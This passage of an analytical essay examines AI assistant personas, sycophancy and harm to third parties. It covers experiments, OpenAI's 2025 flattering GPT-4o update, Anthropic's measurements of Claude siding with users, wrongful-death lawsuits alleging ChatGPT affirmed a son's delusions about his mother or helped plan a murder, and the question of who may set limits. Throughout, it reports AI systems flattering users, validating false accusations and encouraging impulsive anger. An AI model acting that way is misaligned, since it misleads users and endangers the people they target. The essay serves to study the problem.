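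Conlon and Schwardmann asked instead whether people wanted more sycophancy than an ordinary assistant supplies. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like to use the same one again. They knew that the researchers would act on one of these choices for 1% of participants. The more sycophantic version scored slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the evidence for that difference was weak. They much preferred the newer model, GPT-5.2, to GPT-4o.

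These results can all be true if people like some agreement and existing assistants already provide about as much as they want. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. The average user would therefore lose very little under a rule that stopped assistants from becoming far more sycophantic. Someone who had asked for a far more sycophantic assistant would lose more, and a rule requiring every assistant to challenge its user would probably be unpopular.

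*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why extra sycophancy stops being attractive. The study asked 877 people to read other users' conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbots. It found that sycophancy had three parts: excitement, which people tended to like; obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), which they tended to dislike; and uncritical agreement, which drew mixed reactions. Making a chatbot more sycophantic could therefore add unwelcome obsequiousness along with welcome enthusiasm. However, flattery may be easier to spot when someone else is receiving it, so people might react differently in their own conversations.

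People also find an assistant more appealing when it shares their opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain discuss topics such as space exploration and taxes on the rich with an assistant that was either outgoing or reserved and took a fixed position for or against. People found the assistant more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching its personality to theirs had little effect, but introverts trusted the reserved assistant less than extroverts did.

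The assistant's position was random and did not adapt to the user, so the study tested agreement in general, not sycophancy. It still suggests that users' satisfaction with a personalized assistant may depend more on whether it shares their opinions than on whether its manner matches theirs. A company that adjusted its assistants to maximize satisfaction could end up with assistants that share users' politics, even if it only meant to offer different personalities. Participants thought the assistant was more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more when it disagreed.

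### Choice and effects on other people

None of these experiments both let people choose a persona and measured how the choice affected someone else. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people choose, but that study ended with the choice, and in their three-week trial they assigned the assistants at random. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest, because some of their participants' decisions involved other people's money and they asked participants whether they wanted to consult an assistant on each problem. Advice brought people who disagreed closer together at least as much on the problems where they wanted it. But the researchers decided how sycophantic the assistant would be.

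Random assignment is the right way to measure an assistant's effect on the average person, but people who choose a flattering persona may not be average. Suppose half of all users would choose one, and that it would lower their willingness to apologize by 0.2 points, because they seldom apologize anyway, and everyone else's by 0.8. An experiment that assigned the persona at random would find an average drop of 0.5 points, more than double the drop among people who choose it. If the people who chose it were instead more easily swayed than everyone else, the same experiment would underestimate the drop.

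There is some evidence against large differences of this kind. In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that weak social ties, an agreeable temperament and trust in AI advice did not make people more susceptible. Frequent users of AI converged more than others in the 30 decisions, which suggests they were not easier to mislead. But neither study compared people who wanted a flattering persona with people who didn't.

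A better test would ask all participants which persona they wanted, then give the flattering one to half of those who chose it and the default to the other half. After a few weeks, researchers would ask a partner or colleague of each user, who didn't know which persona the user had, how the user had treated them. The researchers could count apologies, arguments and broken promises instead of measuring intentions.

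## Records of real use and reported cases

Companies' records show what assistants tell people who ask about real problems, and court cases describe a few users who went on to hurt or threaten someone else. Unlike the experiments, neither source can show what the same people would have done with a different assistant.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default persona with a new version of its GPT-4o model, which reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" as well as flattering people. Anger and impulsive actions are the most worrying for third parties, since they are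 often directed at other people.

The cause was largely training on people's ratings, as Du and colleagues describe. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

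OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat personality problems as a reason to stop a release. Users' approval is a particularly poor safeguard for other people, such as a brother whom a user calls a thief, because they cannot rate the model's replies.

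The best-known examples from those days involve danger to users themselves. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI did not identify anyone else who was harmed, or estimate how many conversations the change affected. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

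In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the episode, OpenAI argued that a single default could not suit so many people and, as part of its remedy, promised to let users choose from several personalities. That choice helps people who found the flattery irritating, but it doesn't help the partner of someone who enjoyed it and would choose it again.

The update also created something close to an experiment, because many of the same people used ChatGPT before, during and after it. OpenAI could have compared how often they mentioned quarrels, break-ups or sudden resignations in each period, but neither post includes such a comparison.

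### How often Claude takes the user's side

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic measured how often its assistant Claude is sycophantic in ordinary use. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used software to pick out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another Claude model judged whether the assistant was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

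It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships accounted for 12% of requests for guidance but about a third of the sycophantic conversations. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was wrong after hearing only the user's account. In another, it helped people find signs of romantic interest in ordinary friendliness, which could bring the friend unwelcome attention.

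Users often got this agreement by arguing. They pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. People may push back most in conversations where Claude is already likely to give in, so the pushback may not explain the whole difference. Still, it seems that users can get an assistant to side with them by continuing to insist, even without a persona setting.

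These rates are far below the 87% that Cheng and colleagues found, but their figure counted any endorsement, deserved or not, and covered only clear-cut replies. Anthropic counted only sycophancy, and its total includes many conversations about medication or careers with nobody to take sides against. Anthropic also used its own model to grade its product, and people checked only a small subset of the grades.

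Sycophantic advice about relationships made up about 1,100 of the 639,000 conversations, or fewer than 2 in 1,000. At that rate, 100 million conversations would contain about 180,000 such cases. Some of them surely made a quarrel worse, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the user would have asked instead. About a fifth of the people asking for guidance mentioned another source of support, such as friends, family or a professional, and a loyal friend might also have taken the user's side.

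Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations in which users pushed back about their relationships. It tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor and also improved on other topics. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Even so, the result suggests a developer can reduce one-sided advice for all users without removing any persona setting.

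### What an assistant learns in two weeks

An assistant may also become more agreeable as it learns about its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this using real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot that used GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each.

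The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done something wrong. Sometimes a model was first given a student's entire chat history, and sometimes a profile that software had extracted from it, much as a memory feature would.

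| Model | Sycophantic replies without any history | Change with the chat history, in points | Change with the profile, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini excused the user in under a third of its replies without a profile and in about three quarters with one. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues think that instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profiles. If so, the danger comes partly from how developers tell an assistant to use its memory. Gemini and Llama also became more sycophantic, by 9 and 15 points, after long histories of unrelated, computer-generated conversations that contained nothing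 about any user. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant increase with either the students' histories or their profiles, so the problem seems avoidable.

Jain and colleagues' result is more worrying for third parties than Kelley and Riedl's finding that profiles did not change whom models blamed. Kelley and Riedl used random profiles, while Jain and colleagues drew theirs from real conversations, which is closer to how memory works in a real product. The two studies also used different models and scored replies differently. But the ten conflicts were not the students' own, and the students never acted on the advice.

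Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics. The explanations moved towards a student's own views only when the model could infer those views, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Presumably few of the students had revealed their politics in order to adjust the chatbot's persona, so a settings menu would not show them this effect either.

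### The death of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT on YouTube. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that in these videos ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill and affirmed his suspicions that people were conspiring against him. It also affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. He and the chatbot professed love for each other.

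Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in December 2025. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o "emotionally expressive and sycophantic" and instructed it not to challenge false premises. These allegations concern the persona OpenAI supplied, not one Soelberg selected. The estate describes Adams as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT", and argues that she could not protect herself from a danger she could not see. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and described its work on recognizing distress, but did not respond to the substance of the claims.

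The public conversations support part of this account. They show an assistant repeatedly confirming a son's false and frightening belief about his mother, Adams, whom he then killed. They include no discussion of killing her, but the estate says that OpenAI has refused to provide the full history. On the public evidence, a fixed limit that applied only when a user talked about violence would not have helped Adams. A rule against confirming accusations without evidence would have applied to many of the replies, and much earlier.

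It is harder to tell how much difference ChatGPT made. The estate itself describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable. According to Courthouse News, its complaint alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his thinking, which suggests that the ideas began with him. He might have come to fear his mother without an assistant, or a different assistant might have persuaded him to see a doctor.

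Soelberg's estate is also suing OpenAI. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the suit by Adams's estate, in a California state court, focuses on her killing, while his estate's federal suit focuses on his suicide. The same replies are therefore at issue as an alleged cause of harm to both the user and someone else. His estate argues that he was "more than ready to believe" the delusions but would not have killed anyone without ChatGPT. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to put the federal case on hold to wait for the state court to finish.

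No reported ruling has settled whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death. In February, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped her estate's suit with 11 others, over the estate's objection, and paused all 12 until a judge could take over the group. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

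### Other attacks and threats

James Gates, from North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife try to murder him. He survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he claims that ChatGPT encouraged her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists his complaint among several that lawyers filed in San Francisco on 14 October. The group behind his complaint expects it to join the case over Adams's death.

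Gates describes two separate failures. The first is agreeing with a grievance, which a more agreeable persona would presumably do more readily. The second is giving practical help with a murder, which is much closer to Scanlon's example of a recipe for nerve gas. OpenAI says that its presets leave its safety rules unchanged, so helping to plan a murder would be a failure of those rules under any persona.

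In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. Blocking one dangerous user doesn't restrict anyone else's choice of persona. But it works only if someone discovers the danger, and Adams's estate says she did not know what ChatGPT was telling her son.

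Developers sometimes know more about a threat than its victims do. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had considered alerting the police about the shooter months earlier but did not, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Seven families sued in April, and thirty people who were at the school followed in September (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The families mainly complain that OpenAI failed to report a user it had reason to fear, according to OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). A limit on personas would not have fixed that failure to report. The families also allege that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to help, which is a complaint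 about its manner.

A widow is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October 2026 that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

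The English case of Jaswant Singh Chail has gone further than any of these lawsuits, because a criminal court examined his conversations with a chatbot and sentenced him. On Christmas Day 2021, aged 19, he got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He admitted an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

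Sarai's encouragement is on record, but it probably did not give Chail the idea. He joined Replika only that December, and earlier in the year he had applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards in the hope of getting close to the royal family. The companion may still have strengthened his resolve, which would have increased the danger to the person he meant to kill.

### Did the users choose these personas?

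Chail is the only person in these cases known to have chosen a character. The reported claims against OpenAI are about how it built ChatGPT for everyone. When lawyers for several other plaintiffs asked the San Francisco court to group their cases, they blamed ChatGPT's lasting memory, human-like manner and "heightened sycophancy", but not a preset.

This is weak evidence that presets are safe, because most of these events happened before users had much to choose from. OpenAI introduced its warmth scale in December 2025, after Adams's death, the alleged poisoning of Gates and the Florida shooting. But users could already give ChatGPT written instructions, and the full chat histories in these cases might show whether any of the users had asked it to take their side. For now, the cases support a less agreeable default, or a fixed limit on what any persona may endorse, much more than they support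 removing personality options from a settings menu.

Many of the other lawsuits concern harm to users. KQED, for example, reports on a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon whose father blames ChatGPT for the boy's death. Eight American states sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, mainly for allegedly making false claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and made them dependent. These may be good reasons to restrict a persona, but they rest on the user's own good or right not to be deceived. Counting these cases as harm to third parties would exaggerate how much of that harm is on record.

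### How common are such cases?

None of these records gives a rate of harm to third parties. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions well before the April update, and wrote, "I would love to know how often this actually happens." Anthropic's figures come closest to an answer, but they count sycophantic conversations rather than people hurt by them.

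The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often assistants harm third parties, because it counts a few terrible events many times and leaves out nearly all minor ones. The Tumbler Ridge shooting alone produced at least 37 lawsuits. Someone who loses a friend because of an assistant's one-sided advice is unlikely to sue, and may never learn that an assistant was involved.

The number of users also makes individual cases hard to interpret. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in the month Adams died. Suppose that one in 100,000 of them would kill someone in a given year whatever software they used. That would be 7,000 killers, and many of them might well have had long conversations with ChatGPT beforehand. But if ChatGPT's agreeableness raised the number by 1%, it would cause 70 more deaths a year, and nobody could tell from the case files which deaths those were.

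Chat logs can at least show whether the user or the assistant first made an accusation, whether the assistant questioned it, and whether the user had asked for agreement, so access to them is important. The woman in the stalking case got an order for her former boyfriend's logs within days, but Adams's estate had to sue without the full record of what ChatGPT told her son.

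## What developers limit, and by what right

No reported ruling has yet barred a company from offering particular personas, so developers mostly decide for themselves which ones to offer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they want their models to follow.

### What ChatGPT's users can change

OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition on 29 October 2026. The new edition is organized around five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care.

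Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. ChatGPT should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because neither users nor developers can override that rule. It should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it, even though the Spec has a lower-ranking rule against abuse. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old one and found the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged. A user's explicit instruction still overrides a "user-level" rule, while a "guideline" is a weaker default that can be overridden even without such an instruction.

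These levels matter to someone like the brother whom a user wants to call a thief over an unpaid loan. A user-level rule against endorsing baseless accusations would protect him only until the user typed an instruction overriding it, while an absolute rule would stay in place.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules from the October edition so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. Under the same edition, a preference that the model has guessed must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. A request made once in a particular situation, such as a request for encouragement after a bad day, should not become a lasting preference.

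The Spec also sets the demanding standard that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older OpenAI model, fell short of this standard because it excused users' bad behaviour more often when Jain and colleagues gave it profiles of those users.

### What the Spec does for other people

Two of the five values cover people who are not using ChatGPT. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The brother is clearly affected, but this language is too general to settle how much his interests count against an instruction to take the user's side.

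OpenAI moved its rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the absolute level to the user level, which may weaken the protection of third parties. Side effects matter most when an assistant acts for its user, for instance by rearranging other people's shifts. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but according to Anthropic's model Opus, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The absolute prohibitions still apply whatever the user says about side effects.

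The Spec also discusses a user who might later regret sending an angry email. ChatGPT can raise that possibility and help him reflect, but it should not treat its guess about his eventual decision as a decision he has already made. This seems a sensible way to treat an adult. But OpenAI's reason is the sender's regret, and some senders never feel any. Protecting the recipient then requires a different reason, which is the email's effect on her.

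### Sycophancy in OpenAI's rules and models

OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy well before 2026. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, cites the flattering GPT-4o update as an example of a gap between rules and behavior. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A user's statement that his brother stole $400 could be such a premise.

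On the day it published the October edition, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-6 in ChatGPT that would make replies shorter and less flattering. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the announcement. The update covered free users, Go subscribers and signed-out users. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over once they reach their GPT-6 message limit. Perhaps their main model was already less flattering, or perhaps OpenAI was reluctant to change what subscribers were paying for.

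Models also don't always follow the rules their developers publish. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These rates cover the whole Spec, so they are less informative about sycophancy than Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. The constitution allows users to ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback, and it has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. In most other cases, Anthropic relies on Claude to weigh considerations such as how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether the person at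 risk has consented. Because consent counts, users have more latitude over risks to themselves than over risks to others, which is close to Mill's distinction.

The constitution also states that Claude should not be sycophantic, flatter users or try to maximize engagement, and that it should be honest and considerate towards people it is not working for, such as the other side in a negotiation, without representing their interests. The second instruction is more specific than OpenAI's reference to "those affected", but the brother, unlike the other side in a negotiation, is not there to speak up, and Claude knows about him only from the man who is angry with him. Anthropic found that a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships were sycophantic, which suggests that its principles are hardest to apply in such cases.

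xAI permits much more, and ChatGPT's presets include nothing comparable to Grok's conspiracy and "unhinged" modes. Companion apps also give users a lot of freedom, and Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, cite Character.AI, where users can adapt a chatbot to a specific personality. The differences between these companies show that technology does not dictate where the limits go.

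### Millions of personas

Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, made the company's clearest public case for variety in November 2025. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, she argued that no single default could suit all of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users. She looked forward to "millions of different ways ChatGPT shows up in the world", which she thought far better than having OpenAI decide how one version should sound for everyone.

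But she opposed personalization that only reinforced users' worldviews or told them what they wanted to hear. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might consider making him always agree with her, but it was "pretty clear" that this would be a mistake. She argued that AI should sometimes challenge us, as people who are good for us do. She described where to draw the line as one of the central questions OpenAI debates.

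Simo's reasons are about the user's own long-term good. She did not mention the colleagues and children who would have to deal with someone whose husband never told her she was wrong. Her limit can therefore be criticised as paternalistic, and a reader who thought of ChatGPT as a friend replied that she hoped OpenAI would lean towards "autonomy and adult agency". That reply would be a much weaker objection to a limit that protected someone else.

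Gârbacea goes further than Simo and argues that developers should train models on individual preferences. The usual method combines many raters' preferences into one score, which she compares to making shoes in a single size. Most of the raters are English-speaking, Western and educated, so a model asked what a wedding looks like tends to describe a Western one. She considers users' satisfaction weak evidence that this works, because they have never tried an assistant fitted to them. In reply to the worry that personalized assistants would manipulate people, she argues that a single assistant also steers them, towards sameness. She cites a study in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after prolonged use of AI.

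She proposes fairly strict safeguards. Users should be able to see, correct and delete what an assistant has learned about them, and should still encounter views that challenge their own. Outsiders should audit the systems, and testers should look for ways personalization could harm third parties. She would let users personalize tone, style and length freely, but would require safeguards for value-laden or emotionally charged subjects. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms third parties should stay the same for everyone.

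Gârbacea justifies this sorting by whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or other people. The principle is attractive, but tone can affect other people too. The warmth-training study in *Nature* found that making a model friendlier could also make it less accurate, so a developer has to test a tone setting before treating it as harmless. Gârbacea also wants universal rules against content that could harm the user, which an argument about effects on others can't support. It is also unclear where an ordinary family quarrel belongs, since it is emotionally charged but may also end with harm to the brother.

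### Who sets the bounds?

Kirk and colleagues also favour personalization within bounds, but they focus more on who should set those bounds. They argue that asking which values a model should follow also means asking whose values it should follow. They describe the usual method as a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which fewer than 100 people typically give feedback under guidelines written by a few developers and researchers. Letting users shape their own assistants would spread that power more widely and respect a greater range of values, but it could also reinforce users' biases, divide society and help people with malicious aims.

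They doubt that one can separate effects on individuals from effects on society, because individual effects accumulate into social ones. If an assistant reinforces one user's biases, that user misunderstands the world, and if this happens to enough people, society becomes polarized. This is a problem for Gârbacea's distinction between internal and external effects, though it doesn't show that every individual effect will accumulate.

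Kirk and colleagues recommend a hierarchy of rules based on risk. *Personalisation within Bounds*, a 2023 version of their proposal, described three tiers. Governments would prohibit some outputs everywhere, companies could add their own restrictions, and users would tailor whatever remained.

This division of labour is sensible, but the middle tier, where companies set limits, is the hardest to justify. An elected government gets its authority from voters, and a user is choosing for himself, but a company's restrictions bind people who never gave it authority over them.

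### A company's right to refuse

A company does not need authority to restrict speech in order to decline to sell something. A publisher may reject a manuscript without censoring its author, who can take it elsewhere or print it himself. If ChatGPT won't call a man's brother a thief, the man loses a helper, which is a much smaller loss than his freedom to speak.

A company also shares responsibility for what its product tells people. It trained the model, sells access to it, and can test how it responds when a user says "take my side". If someone does harm at a friend's urging, we usually hold the friend partly to blame, and it would be odd if a company could avoid all blame by pointing to the user's settings. A developer that may be held responsible for a reply has good reason to want some control over it.

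These arguments show that a company may refuse, but they don't show that every refusal is wise. OpenAI would be within its rights to withdraw Cynical because some people found it vulgar, but it would be depriving other users of something they enjoyed.

The comparison with publishers is less reassuring when there are only a few of them, and a handful of companies now provide assistants to more than a billion people. If three publishers produced nearly all books, their shared tastes could keep an opinion out of circulation as effectively as a law. Mill worried about social pressure as well as legislation, so he would presumably have worried about this concentration too.

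Nobody elected these companies either. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is reluctant to settle moral questions for society, but it can't avoid doing so to some extent, because letting an assistant agree with everybody also reflects a moral view. It can also make such decisions privately. In the October edition, OpenAI cut back passages on kindness and love of humanity as part of retiring its style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style, but neither he nor ChatGPT's users had a vote on the change.

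This objection is strong when people reasonably disagree, as they do about abortion or immigration. It is much weaker for slander and threats, which people of almost any politics regard as wrong. Gârbacea suggests that companies could earn some legitimacy by setting limits through open deliberation and letting people contest them. OpenAI already publishes its Spec and lets anyone reuse it. This lets users criticize the Spec, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to consider their criticism.

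### The interest in flattery

Companies may also be tempted to restrict too little, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to an assistant that had endorsed them. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reported that mistakes with personality can drive users away. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with a user that ChatGPT's humanity was its most distinguishing characteristic.

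A company could limit personalities too much, by imposing values no one elected it to impose, and also too little, to keep users engaged. For example, it might forbid a political joke that would embarrass it but allow the flattery that keeps people subscribing. Its right to refuse a persona therefore gives little assurance that it will refuse the most harmful ones.

Some evidence suggests that the temptation has limits. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits not to optimize for revenue or for time on its site that does not benefit users. TechRadar reports that the company has also reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT's replies. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want more sycophancy than an ordinary assistant already supplied, so a company may gain little by adding more, though it might still lose users by removing what is there now. A company with money at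 stake is also a poor judge of its own restraint. It would be easier to trust if it published a sycophancy rate for each new model and let outsiders check it.

### If users can go elsewhere

Rival products weaken the complaint about concentrated power. An adult who dislikes OpenAI's limits can try Grok or a companion app, and someone with a little technical skill can download a model and run it. Kirk and colleagues explain that users can retrain such a model or add their own instructions to the start of every conversation. Once the model is on a user's computer, its developer cannot reliably enforce a fixed limit.

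But leaving is harder than this suggests. Many paying subscribers told OpenAI that memory was among the most valuable parts of ChatGPT, and a user who switches may have to start with an assistant that knows nothing about him. Simo also reported that many people prefer simple, guided choices to open-ended ones, so few of them are likely to set up a model at home. If all the large companies adopted the same limit, most users would in practice have to accept it.

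Competition also weakens the case for a limit, because some users may move to a rival product and cause harm there. Suppose that 1,000 people use a persona that always takes their side, and that each causes other people one unit of harm on average. The company introduces a fixed limit that prevents all of this harm among the users who stay. If 200 users leave for a product with no limits, where each causes three units of harm, the total falls from 1,000 to 600. If 400 leave, it rises to 1,200. The limit reduces total harm only if fewer than a third of the users leave, and that threshold would be lower if the most vengeful users left first.

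The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a limit should remove as little as possible of what users like. A man whose assistant gives him sympathy and careful attention may not switch to another just because it won't call his brother a thief. He is more likely to switch if it refuses coldly. One of Simo's readers made a similar point about companionship, predicting that less scrupulous companies would provide it if conscientious ones would not.

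The possibility that users might get harmful encouragement elsewhere is a reason to design limits carefully. It doesn't excuse a company for supplying that encouragement, because almost any seller of a harmful product could say that someone else would have sold it.

### From blunt replies to revenge

The case for a limit depends much more on what a user asks an assistant to endorse than on how he wants it to sound.

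| What the user wants | Who mainly bears the cost | Case for a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A blunt tone | The user, who asked for it | Very weak |
| Constant praise | Usually the user | Weak for adults |
| Agreement with false claims | Depends on the claim | Strong if others could be hurt |
| Encouragement of revenge | The target | Very strong |

A blunt tone mostly affects the person who requested it, and the tests of models retrained to be cold gave little sign that such a tone makes answers less accurate. OpenAI's willingness to roast a consenting user is therefore reasonable. But the user can consent only for himself, so if he wants a roast of his brother to post online, the brother's interests count too.

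Constant praise is harder to judge. Telling a writer "well done for finishing your novel" is harmless, but "publishers will fight over it" could cost them a year's wages. For adults, that risk supports making candor the default and easy to switch to. Praise can also harm other people. If a landlord who installed his own boiler asks an assistant to admire the work, and it assures him that the boiler is safe, his tenants could be hurt. Any persona can congratulate him on his effort, but it shouldn't call the boiler safe when nobody has inspected it.

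Some false claims are much more likely than others to harm third parties. If a user wants his assistant to agree that the Earth is flat, hardly anyone else will suffer. A company may still refuse because it doesn't want its product to assert falsehoods, but harm to others adds little to that reason. Harm to others is a much stronger reason to refuse when a parent wants confirmation that a herbal remedy will cure a child's infection, or when a man wants to hear that his brother is a thief. A fixed limit could stop the assistant from presenting such claims as true while letting it discuss them or write a story about a character who believes them.

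When an assistant encourages revenge, there is an identifiable target and often a clear wrong. Suppose a woman wants to send her former partner's private messages to his employer, and asks her assistant to tell her that he deserves it. He could lose his job and his privacy, and an assistant that urged her on would be taking part. No persona setting should permit the assistant to do so. It could still sympathize with her anger, or help her report a real crime to the police.

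The hard cases are those where the user may be partly right. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the answer is unclear. A better example would be a woman who says her former partner stole from her and wants help telling his employer. If this is true and he handles money at work, the employer may need to know. The assistant can't tell whether it is true from her account alone, but it can ask what evidence she has and help her write a factual complaint that leaves out any private messages.

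## What governments limit, and by what right

A state needs a stronger reason to impose a limit than a company needs to decline to sell something. A man who wants a chatbot to call his brother a thief can try Grok if ChatGPT refuses, but he has almost nowhere else to go if a law makes every company refuse. States also back their rules with penalties, which under the European Union's AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

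A government also has a stake in what AI personalities say about it. If ChatGPT tells users that the finance minister is competent, the minister gains much more than OpenAI does. Scanlon used the power to ban misleading political speech as an example of a power that threatens people's interest in making up their own minds.

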